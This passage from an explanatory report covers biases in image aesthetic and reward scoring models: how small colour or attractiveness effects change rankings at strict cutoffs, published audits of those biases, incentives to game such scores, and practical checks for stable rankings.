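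A burst of frames on a phone is a short list with closely spaced scores. If 90 frames have a standard deviation of only 0.1, a gain of 0.05 moves a frame in the middle up about 17 places, or a fifth of the list. In the collection of 10,000, the same gain moves an image up by less than 3% of the list. But choosing the wrong frame from a burst often does little harm, because many of the clips that Zhang and Hong studied contained more than one good shot.

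### What a strict cutoff leaves out

Small changes have their largest relative effect at a strict cutoff. Schuhmann lists how many images reached each score:

| Minimum score | Images |
|---|---|
| 4.75 | 939 million |
| 5 | 600 million |
| 6 | 12 million |
| 6.25 | 3 million |
| 6.5 | 625,000 |

Raising the cutoff from 6.25 to 6.5 removes 79% of the images that passed at 6.25. If the number of passing images falls at a constant percentage rate between those cutoffs, adding 0.1 to every score would let almost 90% more images past 6.5, but only about 20% more past 5. So a photographer whose usual editing style adds an undeserved 0.1 to their scores would be nearly twice as likely to get a picture into the strictest set, assuming their scores are otherwise typical.

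In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION model, partly by scoring about 330,000 images of art. In WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western art, the median score was 5.90 for portraits and 5.36 for illustrations. The medians differed by about half a point, but 4.9% of portraits reached the cutoff of 6.5, about eight times the 0.6% of illustrations that did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached it. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of French street scenes, 208 scored above the cutoff, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

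The pattern extended beyond art. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

The ratings behind the model explain some of this. About 60% of its training images came from AVA, so most were photographs. Nearly all the rest were AI-generated pictures, each typically rated by one member of a small group of enthusiasts. Schuhmann chose the final model because its rankings looked best to him, although some alternatives had slightly lower errors.

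The audit by Taylor and colleagues shows how a moderate preference turns into near-total exclusion at a strict cutoff. A preference for bright or saturated photos would have the same effect, though most of the differences the audit found concern subject and medium rather than colour. The audit also can't show which scores are wrong, because Taylor and colleagues did not edit any images or collect new ratings.

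### Attractive faces and leaderboards

The closest published test of how graded edits affect scores and rankings changed faces instead of colour. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an editing network to change 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits. They made four versions of each portrait per attribute, at random strengths in either direction, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured how closely the scores from seven models tracked the strength of each edit.

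| Scoring model | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Blond hair (0.37) | 0.31 at most |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | 0.27 at most |

The first five are reward models, and several of them started from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP shows no preference for attractive faces, so the reward models probably picked it up from human choices. The editing network may have changed other things along with attractiveness, so the researchers also ran HPSv3 on two sets of real photos. The correlation was weaker there, at 0.35 in both.

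Forty-seven participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photos. Like the reward models, they tended to rank the more attractive of two real faces higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. So the reward models may be predicting human choices quite accurately. A high score for an attractive face is a mistake if the score is meant to measure image quality, but not if it is meant to measure what people choose.

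To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated one from the participants' rankings using Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. When less attractive real photos competed with more attractive generated ones, the generated ones finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real photos had the more attractive faces, they led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52%.

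The 124 points are not an estimate of the error in any existing leaderboard, because the researchers built the two teams to differ in attractiveness. That difference was much larger in the first match (34 points out of 100) than in the second (10). Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so liking an image may have raised its attractiveness rating. Still, the method would suit colour well, since researchers could replace attractiveness with saturation, brightness or fading and have people rate each strength of edit.

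### Should there be one standard of beauty?

Ranking images by a single score implies judging them all by one standard. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training image generators towards such a standard overrides people who deliberately want something else, such as clashing colours, harsh light or a sad face.

One experiment used 2,928 AVA photos with intentional effects such as grain, blur or extreme exposure. For each photo, a language model wrote one description that included the effect and one that left it out. An image generator made a clean picture from the second description, and HPSv3 scored both images against the first description. Although only the photo was meant to have the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photos that imitated the flaws of old film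 and about 8 for extreme exposure.

HPSv3 therefore seems to reward polish more than a match with the description. Its scores may still reflect average taste, since many viewers might also prefer the clean picture. In a separate test, models had to choose which of two generated images fitted an unconventional request. HPSv3 was right 38% of the time, compared with 85% for PickScore and 91% for CLIP. PickScore also learned from human preferences, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily make a model mark down unusual styles.

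The practical case for a common standard is that a search engine has to rank its results, usually with little information about the searcher's taste. Microsoft reports that the third version of Bing's aesthetic model had a click-through rate 36% higher than the second, which suggests that a better estimate of general taste is useful. But the third version was also trained on the votes of judges who disagreed with the majority, which the second left out, and it gives two images similar scores when opinion is split. Part of the gain may have come from accounting for this disagreement.

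In response to the practical case, Guo and colleagues argue that pleasing the majority should not make results worse for everyone else, and that some generators already handle both polished and unconventional requests well. Their argument is strongest when a user has asked for a particular look. If a user asks for a faded 1970s look and the scorer marks the result down for low contrast, the score is wrong by the standard that matters to that user. For an open search such as "sunset", average taste is a reasonable default.

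Filtering training data is harder to defend on the same grounds. A search engine can show a low-ranked photo to someone who scrolls down or asks for that style, but a generator can't learn from a photo the filter removed.

### Who has a reason to change a score

Owners have a real motive to hide their photos. Taylor and colleagues found that sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, supply a larger share of the images scoring above 6.5 than of the full dataset. A photographer could get a picture scoring 6.55 out of the strictest set by lowering its score slightly, but getting it out of the set that trained the first Stable Diffusion would take a drop of more than 1.5 points. The colour filters in the Pixel Privacy task suggest that a large drop would often spoil the picture.

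If a ranking model favours bright or saturated images, a seller may be able to move a product photo up the ranking by adjusting one slider. But there is a limit to this, because a buyer who sees a brilliant red coat and receives a dull one may send it back.

Developers who want a better benchmark result have the best opportunity to exploit a scoring model's biases. They can often run the model on their own computers as many times as they like, and they can adjust every image their system produces. Small gains can be enough to change a ranking. On Deng and colleagues' larger test set, the top two methods were less than 0.002 apart in aesthetic score. A developer could also exploit a colour bias unintentionally by training ten versions of a generator and keeping the one with the highest score.

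None of the studies cited above documents anyone manipulating a real ranking with ordinary colour edits. Gushchin and colleagues warn that attacks on quality models could distort search rankings and benchmark results, but they don't name an incident. Deng and colleagues don't suggest that anyone made CSGO's colours vivid to win a comparison. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because brightening a product photo to raise a model's score looks the same as brightening it to appeal to customers.

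### Practical checks

A site can test how stable a score is by scoring several harmless edits of each photo, such as slightly warmer, cooler, brighter and darker versions. It should first confirm with viewers that these edits barely change people's ratings. Suppose two photos both score 5.1 and the cutoff is 5. If the edited versions of the first photo score between 5.0 and 5.2, the site can be fairly confident in the result. If the edited versions of the second score between 4.6 and 5.3, a trivial edit is enough to move it across the cutoff. Using the median score of all the versions makes the decision steadier but requires running the model several times per photo.

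The median doesn't remove a bias that all the versions share. A heavily over-saturated photo is still over-saturated after a small adjustment in either direction. To deal with such a bias, the site can measure each edit's average effect on the model's scores over a few thousand photos, compare it with the effect on people's ratings and correct for the difference.

Mannering and colleagues tried a correction of this kind for attractiveness:

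new score = old score + β₀ × A + β₁

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to 1,000 images. On 9,000 other images from one generator, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Applying the method to colour would need two changes. People do like some saturation, so the correction should remove only the part of the effect that their ratings don't share. It would also need a curve instead of a straight line, because appeal seems to rise with saturation and then fall.

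Small differences in score should count as ties. In the invented collection of 10,000 photos, about 1,140 score within 0.1 of a photo in the middle of the ranking, so that photo's exact rank means very little. A site could group scores into bands 0.3 wide and order the photos within each band by relevance or date instead of score.

However, bands don't reduce the average benefit of manipulation. If an edit raises scores by 0.1, two photos in three stay in the same band and gain nothing, but the third moves up a band and gains about three times as many places as it would without bands. Photos near the edge of a band therefore need more careful checking. On a leaderboard, the simplest rule is to let two systems share a place if a harmless edit to their images could swap their order.

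Comparing images in pairs is a good way to take that closer look. *An Universal Image Attractiveness Ranking Framework* (2018), the paper behind an earlier Bing model, argues that absolute scores are hard for judges to give because each score in effect places an image among hundreds of thousands of others. The human check of the edited pairs from Jia and colleagues also modestly favoured comparison. Comparing every pair among 10,000 photos would take about 50 million comparisons, but the 20 photos nearest a cutoff need only 190. Comparison doesn't remove a shared bias, though, as Mannering and colleagues' participants saw the faces side by side and still favoured the attractive ones.

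Finally, people should keep rating a sample of the photos, including those that the model rejected. If viewers would have kept 10% of 200 randomly chosen rejects, the true figure for all rejects is probably between about 6% and 14%. To check for colour-related errors, a site should take separate samples of faded, black-and-white and strongly saturated photos, because an error confined to one style can disappear in the overall average. It should also choose its raters and the question it asks them carefully, since both can change the ratings.
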